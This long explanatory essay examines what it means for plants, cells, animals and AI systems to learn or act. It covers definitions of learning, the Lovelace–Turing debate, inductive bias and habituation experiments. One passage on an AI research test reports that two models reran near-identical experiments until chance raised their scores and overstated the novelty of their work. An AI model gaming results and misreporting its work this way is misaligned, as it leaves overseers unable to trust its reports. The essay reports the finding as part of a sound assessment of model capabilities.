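# When does an artificial system really learn and act? Naturalistic tests of learning and agency

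## What is being claimed when we say that a system learns, adapts or acts?

Learning and agency are basic concepts in psychology, biology, philosophy and computer science. Learning, roughly, is change through experience. Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, rather than merely being moved or responding. People first attributed both to humans and other animals. Some biologists now say that plants and single cells learn and pursue goals, and engineers say much the same of robots and of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether such statements are literally true or figures of speech depends partly on facts about the systems and partly on what a speaker claims by using these words.

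### Learning and adaptation

Researchers have no generally agreed definition of learning. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects more than fifty from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. Researchers mainly disagree about whether to define learning as a change in behaviour or as a change inside the system that makes new behaviour possible.

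Those who define learning by behaviour have a practical argument. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) defines learning in all these systems as changes in how a system responds that result from regularities in its environment, such as a bell that always precedes food. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explained that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so defining learning by storage would make them hard to compare. Changes in response are easier to look for because an observer can do so without examining the system's internal workings.

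A system can learn without showing it in its behaviour. A rat that has explored a maze with no food in it may behave no differently until food appears, when it finds the way faster than a rat new to the maze. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, call this difficulty behavioural silence and conclude that a definition of learning has to mention the internal change. They propose that a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change as a result, so that it could now behave differently and would react differently to the same information. For example, someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on hearing it again. A hormone's direct effect on behaviour is not learning, but if the body responds differently to the next dose, most people would call that response learned. The definition excludes growth and ageing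 to the extent that they do not depend on information from the environment.

The two camps disagree less than one might expect from the number of definitions. Lövdén and colleagues leave the inner mechanism unspecified so that machines can qualify, and they expect most behavioural theorists to accept that some structural change underlies every change in behaviour. The dispute matters mainly for unfamiliar systems, where nobody yet knows what changed.

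A workable, largely behavioural definition is that learning is a lasting change in a system's behaviour that results from its experience and improves that behaviour by some standard. "Experience" need not involve awareness. Davies (2017), in *What is Learning?*, limits it to what a system's sensory apparatus can detect. "Improves" is contentious because people also learn things that harm them. For example, a traumatised soldier may learn to dive under the table whenever a helicopter passes. Davies answers that the purpose of learning is to improve future action, even when it fails to do so, just as the purpose of digestion is to nourish an animal, even when the animal digests poison. This preserves the definition but relies on a notion of purpose that itself needs explaining.

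Looser definitions of learning cover many systems. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* argues that plants learn, using Barron and colleagues' broad definition of learning as processing information from experience to update a system's properties. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, notes that if learning is any computation that uses input to improve performance, then a word processor learns when its user picks a new font. *Cognition spaces* (2026) reports the worry that such permissive definitions trivialise cognition by extending it to anything responsive. It also describes the opposite attitude, common in research on unconventional minds, that the boundary should be found by experiment, by applying the tools of behavioural science to unfamiliar systems and seeing how far they work.

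Adaptation is a broader notion than learning. It covers any change that makes a system fit its circumstances better, whether through learning, evolution, design or physical accommodation, as when skin forms a callus in response to friction. For networks of interacting parts, Sawicki, Berner and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems*, distinguish the system's current activity, X, from its structure, Y, which is typically the strengths of its connections. A network is adaptive if its activity changes those connections, and non-adaptive if Y stays constant whatever X does (dY/dt = 0). This definition does not require the change to carry information or serve a goal of the system's own.

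### Agency and norms

A dog acts when it trots to its bowl, but not when someone carries it there. Philosophers have mostly approached this difference by studying people who form intentions and carry them out. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that this starting point makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. This difficulty explains the interest in minimal agency, the simplest form, which requires no language, reflection or consciousness.

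According to Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, a goal-directed system shows persistence and plasticity: it holds its course towards an end despite disturbances, and changes course when a disturbance calls for it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for example, would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, but keep running straight if the gazelle did. An experimenter can test claims like these by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same and checking whether the behaviour changes to suit. An amoeba hunting smaller cells shows a comparable pattern, even though it has no nervous system.

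A goal sets a norm, a standard by which a system's activity can succeed or fail. A cheetah that turns left when the gazelle has gone right has made a mistake, but a stone that rolls left has not, because it has no goal. A thermostat can also fail, by leaving the heating on in a hot room. Fulda distinguishes the goals of thermostats and guided missiles, which are derivative because they come from designers, from the goals of organisms, which are their own. On this view, only systems with goals of their own are agents. Many computer scientists use "agent" more broadly, for anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, including thermostats.

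### The naturalistic constraint

Scientists in some fields distrust talk of goals because it was once tied to beliefs in vital forces and cosmic purposes. Researchers who want to keep it therefore accept what may be called the naturalistic constraint, which has two parts. First, physical processes and their history must explain a system's capacity to learn, adapt or act, without assuming an unexplained mind inside it. Second, the capacity must belong to the system itself and not only to an observer's interpretation of it.

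Fulda asks for the physical conditions that make something an agent, stated without presupposing agency. Saying that a robot chooses well because it contains a module that makes good choices would not meet this requirement, because it leaves the module's good choices unexplained.

An observer can supply meaning that a system lacks. A memory-foam mattress is designed to yield to a sleeper's body for comfort, but Davies considers it a poor example of learning because, in its ordinary use, the dent doesn't represent anything. If someone comes home, sees the dent and infers that a visitor has been lying there, the dent becomes information for that person, not for the mattress. A similar doubt arises about agency. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, told Quanta Magazine in *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that one has to distinguish the idea that organisms are agents from the idea that they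 merely act as if they were. Some philosophers doubt that the observer's contribution can be separated so cleanly.

### Three questions

Arguments about learning machines often go astray because the parties are answering different questions. Three need separating:

1. Did the system change through experience?
2. Where did its capacity to change come from?
3. Whose standard does the change serve?

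In ordinary cases of learning, several features occur together, and we have no reason to separate them. A child who learns to ride a bicycle changes through practice, using a body and brain that no engineer built, to get something the child wants. Definitions of learning tend to combine these features too. Davies lists four marks of learning: the change affects how the system stores or processes information, it serves to improve future action, it responds to the system's experience, and the system itself carries it out. An event is a better example of learning the more of these marks it has. Skills downloaded into a brain, as in the *Matrix* films, would be a bad example, since something outside the person makes the change. If people could improve their own brains by operating on them, Davies would have to accept that as learning, and admits that this sounds strange.

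Machine learning adopted a less demanding definition. In 1997, Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience (Barron and colleagues include this in their collection). This definition specifies what counts as changing through experience but leaves the other two questions open, and anyone can choose the measure.

### A thermostat, a rat and a robot

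A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. After a winter of use, the thermostat responds to a given temperature just as it did when new, so it has not changed through experience. Its designer gave it the capacity to respond by choosing the metals, and whoever turned the dial set its standard, say 20 degrees. Even so, it has some of the marks of goal-directedness. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer, until the room is warm again. Any account of agency must either count this device as an agent or explain what it lacks.

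In operant conditioning, behaviour changes because of its own consequences. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, a 2026 review, gives the textbook case of a rat that can get food by pressing a lever while a light is on. The rat first presses by accident, gets food, and then presses more often when the light is on. It has changed through experience on both the behavioural and the mechanistic definition. The experimenter arranged the link between lever and food, but the rat's capacity to be conditioned came from evolution. Food is good for the rat whatever the experimenter wants, so most people would say that the standard is the rat's own. It is much harder to say why, and philosophers have offered the animal's history of learning and its need to stay alive as rival answers.

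The third case is faked learning. A robot arm stacks cups in front of an audience, dropping half of them on Monday, a third on Tuesday and none by Friday. A programmer wrote the whole week's movements in advance, with the clumsy ones first and the accurate ones last. The robot's behaviour has changed, and the change is lasting and an improvement, but it does not depend on experience. If someone had glued the cups to the table on Monday, the robot would have made the same movements on Friday. De Houwer and Hughes count it a merit of their definition that it separates learning from programming a system and from damaging it. A behavioural definition can therefore exclude the robot, provided that it considers what caused the change in behaviour as well as whether behaviour changed. The capacity and the standard both come from the programmer.

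The case is harder if the programmer watches each day's performance and rewrites the movements overnight. Friday's success now depends on what happened to the cups on Monday, but through the programmer, who seems to be the one learning.

### A trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built from many simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. With different weights, the same input gives a different output. Rothschild stresses that a new network can do nothing useful and that its abilities come from training, which consists of adjusting the weights.

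In supervised learning each training input comes with the correct output, for instance a photograph with the label "cat" or "non-cat". The network produces a guess, a formula called the loss function measures how far off the guess was, and a procedure called gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

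A very simple network multiplies its input by a single weight. Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 6, and the weight starts at 1, so the network outputs 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and its slope with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the first update raises the weight to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The second raises the output to 4.56, and further updates bring the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero. Real networks have a vast number of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together.

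The labels need not come from people. A language model trains on ordinary text by predicting each next word or fragment of a word, and the text supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a system has no correct answers to copy. It acts, receives rewards and comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. In chess the only reward may be a win at the end of a long game, which doesn't show which moves led to it. One way to address this is to train the network to predict how promising each position is, with later positions and final results as the targets. Rothschild concludes that even here much of the learning is supervised. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has objected that supervised learning does not occur in nature. Rothschild grants this for learning from ready-made labels, but suggests that brains may produce something similar by using each moment of experience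 to correct the prediction made just before.

The network changed through experience during training, if experience means input that the system registers. Other data would have produced other weights and other behaviour, a dependence on data that the scripted robot lacks. Developers usually freeze the weights before people use the network, and whether it can learn anything after that is a separate question.

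The network's abilities come only partly from its engineers, who choose the arrangement of units, the loss function and the training data but do not write the weights. A training program adjusts the weights by computing and applying corrections, much as the programmer did overnight for the robot, but automatically and an enormous number of times. The definition does not specify whether this program is part of the system. If we count only the network, something outside the system is changing it, so it lacks one of Davies's four marks. If we also count the training program, the system changes itself.

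The standard seems to be the engineers' own, since they choose what counts as a low loss or a high reward. The company Anthropic also writes its standard out in prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model Claude, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. This doesn't show that the network's goals can only be borrowed. A rat's liking for food is a product of evolution, not the rat's choice, and we still regard the hunger as the rat's own. But food also keeps the rat alive, and it is not obvious what a low loss does for a network.

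### What hangs on the answers

The dispute over agency is partly about scientific explanation. Some proponents of biological agency hold that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that this claim is theoretically unsound and that current biology does not support it. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that talk of an organism's decisions is just shorthand for the mechanism that determines its behaviour. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work he and Gawne criticise, replies that there is nothing "spooky" in the proposal and that it makes testable claims. Fulda's test, which is also fair for machines, is whether goals explain anything that the parts and their causes do not already explain.

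Whether a system learns or acts also bears on who is responsible for what it does. When the scripted robot breaks a cup, we blame the programmer, who specified the movement. When a trained network does something that no one specified or foresaw, its behaviour is harder to trace back to a person. That alone doesn't make the network responsible, because minimal agency falls far short of what courts and ordinary morality require for responsibility. But it still matters how much of the behaviour the designers built in.

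A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Whether an AI system has it has become a practical matter for at least one developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company entertains the possibility that its model has some kind of consciousness or moral status. Showing that a system learns and has minimal agency would not establish either one, since learning and minimal agency by definition don't require consciousness. They are indirectly relevant to moral status because they raise the question of whether a system has standards of its own. If all its standards belong to someone else, it may have no interests of its own.

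## Can a system learn anything that was not already built into it?

### The machine that originates nothing

People were asking whether a machine can produce anything new, or only what people put into it, long before there were neural networks to train or even electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later in the passage, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, she expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form it could process would shed new light on the subject.

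Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that learn. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, the engine could therefore have learned too, given a suitable program. Turing added that nobody can be certain their own original work did not come from something they were taught.

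Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The child program would resemble a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. In the simplest version, the machine becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. This is an early description of reinforcement learning. Turing tried it and taught a machine "a few things", but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information, so a teacher would need another channel, such as a language.

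Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, because a program that fixes how the machine will react to anything that happens to it seems to leave no room for its rules to change. He answered that the permanent rules stay the same while more limited rules change under them, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, for example, the procedure for updating the weights stays fixed while the weights change.

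By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a famous program that learned to play checkers. It scored each position by a weighted sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time, adjusted their weights as it played and replaced the least useful ones with others from the list. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program.

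Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued in *Science* in 1960 that learning machines can exceed the limitations of their designers. Samuel, whose own program was a leading example, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

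But Samuel could not have put in the weights, because he did not know them. They were already in his program only if a procedure contains everything it would produce from every possible experience. Turing had already warned against the similar assumption that a mind grasps all of a fact's consequences as soon as it is presented with the fact.

### An argument that strong learning is impossible

A more radical version of Samuel's view appeared in 2006, when Melkikh, in *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?*, applied it to animals and people as well as machines. He calls learning strong if the system has no prior information about the object it is learning about, and weak if it has some. Weak learning consists of choosing among programs that the system already has. Strong learning, he argues, is impossible, so all programs of behaviour are congenital. The argument concerns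 any system with four properties:

1. The system contains independent internal objects, Q₁ to Qₙ, which are like the words of a language, and operations on them, P₁ to Pₘ. Nothing outside the system can change either. Applying the operations to the objects cannot create a new object, because the result would not be independent.
2. A receptor takes in signals, and the system recognises them by comparing them with its internal objects, working its way down a branching tree.
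3. Some operations drive effectors, such as muscles or motors. All operations serve tasks fixed in advance, and the system maximises a score for how well it solves each task.
4. A memory can store the results of earlier measurements and operations.

Melkikh's first statement is that a pattern matching none of the internal objects cannot lead such a system to solve a new task. The proof considers two cases. If the system recognises nothing in the pattern, no operation applies and the effectors do nothing. If it partly recognises the pattern, as some object Q, it does what it always does with Q. A dog that meets its first hedgehog would either ignore it or treat it as some other small animal. In both cases the list of tasks stays the same. The second statement is that the system cannot update its knowledge base, because its objects and operations cannot increase, by property 1, and no operation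 is defined for an unrecognised pattern.

Melkikh then reinterprets familiar examples of learning. When trial and error succeeds, the successful action must already have been available, so the learning was weak. Conditioning takes several repetitions because a single measurement might be mistaken, and an inborn program starts the response after enough repetitions. A parent's lessons reach its young through their receptors, like any other signal from the environment, and can only trigger programs the young already have.

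Melkikh's property 1 stipulates that a new object must be independent of the old ones. This assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether a system can make new objects out of old ones. By that standard, no recent English book is new, since every book arranges the same letters. For learning, it matters whether the arrangement is new to the system and whether experience produced it.

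The second statement doesn't follow even if we grant property 1. Melkikh defines the knowledge base as the objects, the actions on them and the outcomes of those actions, but his proof deals only with objects and operations. By his definition, a system that stores how badly an action turned out has updated its knowledge base. His algorithm for behaviour under uncertainty also ranks the inborn programs by score. An animal that does better because experience has changed this ranking has learned, both in the ordinary sense and in the sense defined earlier.

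"Congenital" has come to mean "reachable by the system". By that definition, a baby who would learn Finnish in Finland and Japanese in Japan was born with a program for each, along with programs for languages that nobody speaks yet, and a Bronze Age child was born with a program for driving a lorry. If this means only that these children could have learned such things, nobody disagrees, but the word no longer distinguishes someone who can drive from someone who can't.

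Melkikh also objects that, without prior information, nothing guarantees that chance will solve a task. That is true, but a method can work without a guarantee. Natural selection relies on random variation and had no prior information about what animals would need, yet it produced their inborn programs. His model leaves out this process because it excludes systems in which random external effects can change the rules.

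### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had reached a similar conclusion about concepts by a better argument, most famously in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose an experimenter teaches someone the invented word "zim" by holding up cards and saying which are zims. The learner guesses that zims are red and round, checks the guess against the next card, and keeps or revises it. But only someone who can already think of things as red and round can make this guess. The learner has found out what a word means without gaining a new concept. Fodor held that learning a concept always consists in testing hypotheses like this one, and nobody can test a hypothesis they cannot formulate. It follows that concepts not composed of simpler ones must be innate. Experience can trigger these concepts but cannot teach them, much as a moving object triggers following in a newly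 hatched duckling.

Fodor also thought that few everyday concepts can be defined in simpler terms, so he had to count a great many as innate. Critics asked whether Stone Age people could really have been born with the concept of a carburettor.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the premise that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. Her main example, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), is number. Infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, and they can compare larger collections approximately. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Toddlers then learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. They attach "one" to single things, then "two" to pairs some months later, and later still "three" to groups of three. Eventually they notice that each further word goes with one more object, and the rest of the list acquires meaning.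 Carey calls this bootstrapping, because the child first learns an empty structure and then fills it in.

Fodor replied that a child who notices this must already understand "one more", so the last step is another hypothesis made from existing concepts. This seems to me the hardest point for Carey to answer, but it shows only that the child needs the component concepts. A child can understand adding one object to two without yet being able to think of exactly seven.

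Neural networks offer a simpler example of how a system can arrive at a rule without first representing it. The single-weight network described earlier approached the rule "multiply by three" in small steps, without testing it as a hypothesis. A follower of Fodor can reply that this network acquired a habit rather than a concept, but then Fodor's argument no longer covers learning in general.

### Why every learner needs a bias

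Fodor and Melkikh are right that a learner cannot start from nothing. It needs inductive bias, the built-in preferences that let it generalise beyond the cases it has seen, as a small example shows. A function that turns three binary digits into one has eight possible inputs. Each input can lead to 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. A learner has seen the outputs for five inputs and must guess the other three.

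| Input | Output seen | Copy the first digit | Take the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | not seen | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | not seen | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | not seen | 1 | 1 |

Both rules in the table fit everything the learner has seen, but they disagree about 011 and 100. In all, 2³ = 8 functions fit, one for each way of filling in the three gaps. For each gap, four of the functions give 0 and four give 1, so either guess is right for half of them. Averaged over the eight functions, no learning method does better than tossing a coin. In 1996 David Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged over all possible functions, every learning algorithm is equally accurate on cases it has not seen. This result is now known as a no-free-lunch theorem.

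A learner that prefers rules using few digits will choose the rule "copy the first digit", while one that prefers rules treating all digits alike will choose the majority rule. The five observations don't favour either preference. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias can only memorise its examples.

Learning can still succeed despite the theorem. The theorem gives every function equal weight, and when there are many digits, almost all functions are patternless, meaning that they can't be described more briefly than by listing every output. The world we live in is more regular, so a preference for simple rules often helps.

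The need for a bias also does not mean that the bias contains what the learner learns. Suppose a designer restricts a learner to rules that consult at most one digit. There are eight such rules: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy one of the three digits, or reverse one of them. Picking one function out of 256 takes eight yes-or-no choices. The designer has made five of them by cutting 256 functions down to 8, and the observations determine the remaining three by cutting 8 down to 1. The same learner would have learned a different rule from different observations.

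Evolved organisms have biases too. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, with a light flashing and a clicker sounding whenever they drank. Some rats then received electric shocks and others became ill. The ill rats later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Both groups had experienced all the cues together, so the difference must come from a readiness to connect illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds. Evolution could supply that readiness, but the rats had to learn from experience that this particular flavour preceded illness.

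### Degrees of autonomy

If every learner depends partly on what was built into it, it is more useful to ask how much. In the 2021 edition of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning (quoted in Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*). They add that a rational agent should learn what it can to compensate for gaps and errors in that prior knowledge.

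Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Chan and colleagues give factory robots as an example. The scripted cup-stacking robot could run unattended for years and still have no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

One of the textbook's examples is the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away while the beetle is carrying it, the beetle still goes to the nest and makes the plugging movements without it. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the beetle cannot correct that assumption. Samuel's checkers program was more autonomous in this respect because it could correct a wrong weight.

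Russell and Norvig allow an agent to start with some prior knowledge. Without it, the agent would have to begin by acting at random, and most animals that did so would die before they learned much. Reflexes keep a young animal alive while it gathers experience, and it can become more autonomous as that experience grows.

This measure of autonomy is harder to apply to a language model, because its experience consists largely of what people have written. Such a model may rely little on its engineers' knowledge of chemistry or law and heavily on the knowledge of the people who wrote its training data, in which case it is fairly independent of its designers but still depends on other people. The measure also doesn't settle whether learning makes a system's behaviour its own, as the philosopher Fred Dretske held, or whether designers can hand over control.

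### New mathematics and old methods

The best evidence that a system trained on human writing can do more than rearrange it comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the difficulty of computational problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to find. The release included a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

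The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Aaronson (2026) published her first reactions to a paper presenting one in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, but wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a few spot checks detect errors. This one was recursive and unlike the "long code" and "short code" that specialists knew.

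People built and trained the model, chose the problem and told the model to solve it. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the model attempt about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. But nobody supplied the code, because nobody had it. Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine does what we know how to order it to perform. That would be false of this system unless "order" includes telling it to solve a problem that no one can solve. Turing asked whether a machine could resemble an atomic pile above its critical size, so that one idea from outside sets off a whole theory. A short prompt that leads to a new construction and a proof comes close to that.

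An earlier result shows how existing tools can produce something new. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the proof used tools that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but that mathematicians had considered it far-fetched to apply them to this problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom explained that a human would have had to spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, think of translating his construction into other number systems and know a specialised theory well. On Melkikh's criterion this was not strong learning, because the tools already existed, but very little human mathematics would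 meet that criterion either.

Models did much worse at inventing a method for training other models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Their results were compared with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both overstated how new their work was. In a similar test by the company Prime Intellect, also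 without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

These failures are evidence against the originality of those models, but weaker evidence than they seem. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also failed to match it fully, and Owen and Bye conclude that models are limited by carrying out ideas as well as by having them. The models were also compared with a published success, which many human researchers would presumably fail to equal on the same budget. Mathematics may suit current systems better because they can check a step by reasoning, whereas a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy. OpenAI also used a different model and could choose successes to publish from thousands of attempts, while Epoch AI was testing for a single invention.

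The evidence of 2026 supports Wiener's view of solutions and is compatible with Samuel's view of goals. A model that proves a hard theorem sets itself many intermediate problems, such as finding a code with the right properties. Samuel would have called these subsidiary intentions, derived from a goal that people had chosen.

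## How do experimenters tell learning from other changes in behaviour?

Organisms change their behaviour for many reasons besides learning. A runner slows down because of fatigue. A smell seems to fade after a few minutes because the nose responds less to it (sensory adaptation). After a loud bang, people are startled by noises they would normally ignore (sensitisation). Babies get better at walking partly because their muscles and nerves develop (maturation). Sometimes only the organism's surroundings have changed. To rule out one of these explanations, an experimenter adds a comparison for which that explanation and learning predict different results.

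### Habituation

Habituation, perhaps the simplest form of learning, is a decrease in response to a recurring stimulus. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives two examples from organisms without brains. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when touched, and the trumpet-shaped single-celled organism *Stentor* contracts, but both stop responding if the disturbance continues. Ignoring harmless touches benefits them because folding interferes with photosynthesis and contraction interferes with feeding.

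Habituation looks much like fatigue, and recovery after a rest doesn't separate them, since tired muscles recover too. Researchers therefore use a list of ten signs. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this list. Some of the signs would be surprising in an organism that was merely tired. After the response to one stimulus has faded, a different stimulus can bring it back (dishabituation). Responses also fade faster when the stimulus is weak, whereas strong stimuli should be more tiring.

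In a 1906 book on simple organisms, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings considered whether fatigue could explain changes in their behaviour. When he repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeseli*, it bent away, then changed the beating of the tiny hairs that draw in its food, then contracted, and finally detached itself. A tired cell should respond more weakly, but these responses became more drastic. A later attempt to repeat the experiment failed, and specialists largely dismissed Jennings's work. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, point out that this attempt used a different species, and that a recent experiment with *S. roeseli* supports Jennings's findings. Still, such a sequence could be an inborn routine that runs until the irritation stops, so ruling out fatigue doesn't establish learning.

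Biologists have begun to study what changes inside a cell as it habituates. UCSF (2026) reports that *Stentor coeruleus* uses molecular machinery like that of neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs blocking protein production made the cells habituate faster, contrary to their effect in animals.

### Slime moulds and quinine

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. It can spread over hundreds of square centimetres as it creeps towards food. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes an experiment by Boisseau and colleagues in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge of agar jelly once a day to reach food. For some, the jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that slows them down. Over five days, these slime moulds habituated, crossing the quinine in less and less time.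 After two days on plain bridges, they were slow on quinine again.

Nishi and colleagues note that the time the slime moulds took to cross a plain bridge did not depend on how often they had crossed quinine, which suggests they had not simply become faster at crossing bridges through growth or practice. The experimenters also changed the repellent to test whether whatever produces the aversive response had become exhausted. Slime moulds that had habituated to either quinine or caffeine still hesitated at the other, so they could still sense repellents and respond to them.

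This specificity test does not rule out a loss of sensitivity to quinine only. Slime moulds absorb the repellent, and their memory seems closely related to how much of it they retain. Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, found evidence that the memory also depends on the cell's structure. They repeated the quinine experiment in another laboratory, running controls at the same time because the slime moulds' speed varied with the season and even with air movement in the chamber. After four days of training, they cut the network of tubes that carries fluid around the cell, and let the cell heal. Cutting reduced the habituation. In the examples they show, an uncut slime mould took 130 minutes to cross quinine and a cut one took 185. On plain bridges the cut one was slightly faster, at 85 minutes against 105, so cutting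 did not make slime moulds slower in general.

### Pavlovian conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, an organism learns that one stimulus predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food without any training, so food was the unconditioned stimulus. After a metronome regularly came before food, they also salivated at the metronome alone, which had become a conditioned stimulus.

An experimenter can give one comparison group of dogs the metronome without food, to see whether hearing it repeatedly is enough to change their behaviour. This doesn't exclude sensitisation, because these dogs never get the food that might make them more responsive to everything. To exclude it, the experimenter needs a second comparison group that gets the metronome and the food equally often, but not together. Many researchers count sensitisation as a simple form of learning too, but it is not learning that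 one thing predicts another.

Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, used this second control when they tried to reproduce a well-known experiment from the 1960s. Twelve flatworms saw a light for three seconds and received an electric shock during the last second. Twelve others received the same numbers of lights and shocks separately, in random order. If both groups had started contracting at the light, sensitisation would have been the likely explanation, but neither group did. Conditioned worms in the original experiment had gained about 1.4 responses with each block of trials, while the new ones gained none. The researchers suggest that either the worms have changed since the 1960s or the original procedure had some important detail that nobody wrote down. Flatworms have brains, and dozens of older experiments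 reported conditioning them, so one failed experiment is weak evidence that an organism cannot learn.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla made the control for pairing more exact in the 1960s. How well a metronome predicts food depends on a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food, given the metronome) − P(food, given silence)

If food arrives in 40% of the periods with the metronome and 10% of the silent ones, ΔP is 0.3 and the metronome helps predict food. If food arrives in 40% of both, which experimenters call a truly random control, ΔP is zero. The dog does not become conditioned in this case, even though the metronome and food coincide as often as before.

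Experimenters can also change which behaviour works. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, gets faster at swimming down and out of a narrow tube with repetition, which looks like learning by trial and error. Hinkle and Wood ran a similar experiment on *Stentor* in 1994, but put the exit at the top for some cells. Those cells also swam downwards more and more often, although this did not get them out.

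### Gelber and the bacteria-coated wire

In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported that *Paramecium aurelia*, which eats bacteria, could learn to approach a wire. As Gershman and colleagues recount, she dipped the wire into a culture of the cells for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third training trial she first coated it with bacteria. Before and after training, she counted how many cells clung to the clean wire. More trained cells clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, she gave another group the wire without bacteria. These cells showed no increase, so exposure to the wire alone was not enough to cause one.

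Gelber then tested how long the effect lasted. Three hours after training, it was still there if she had spaced the trials widely, but not if she had run them close together. Spacing also helps bees and people remember. In later work, she found retention for up to 12 hours.

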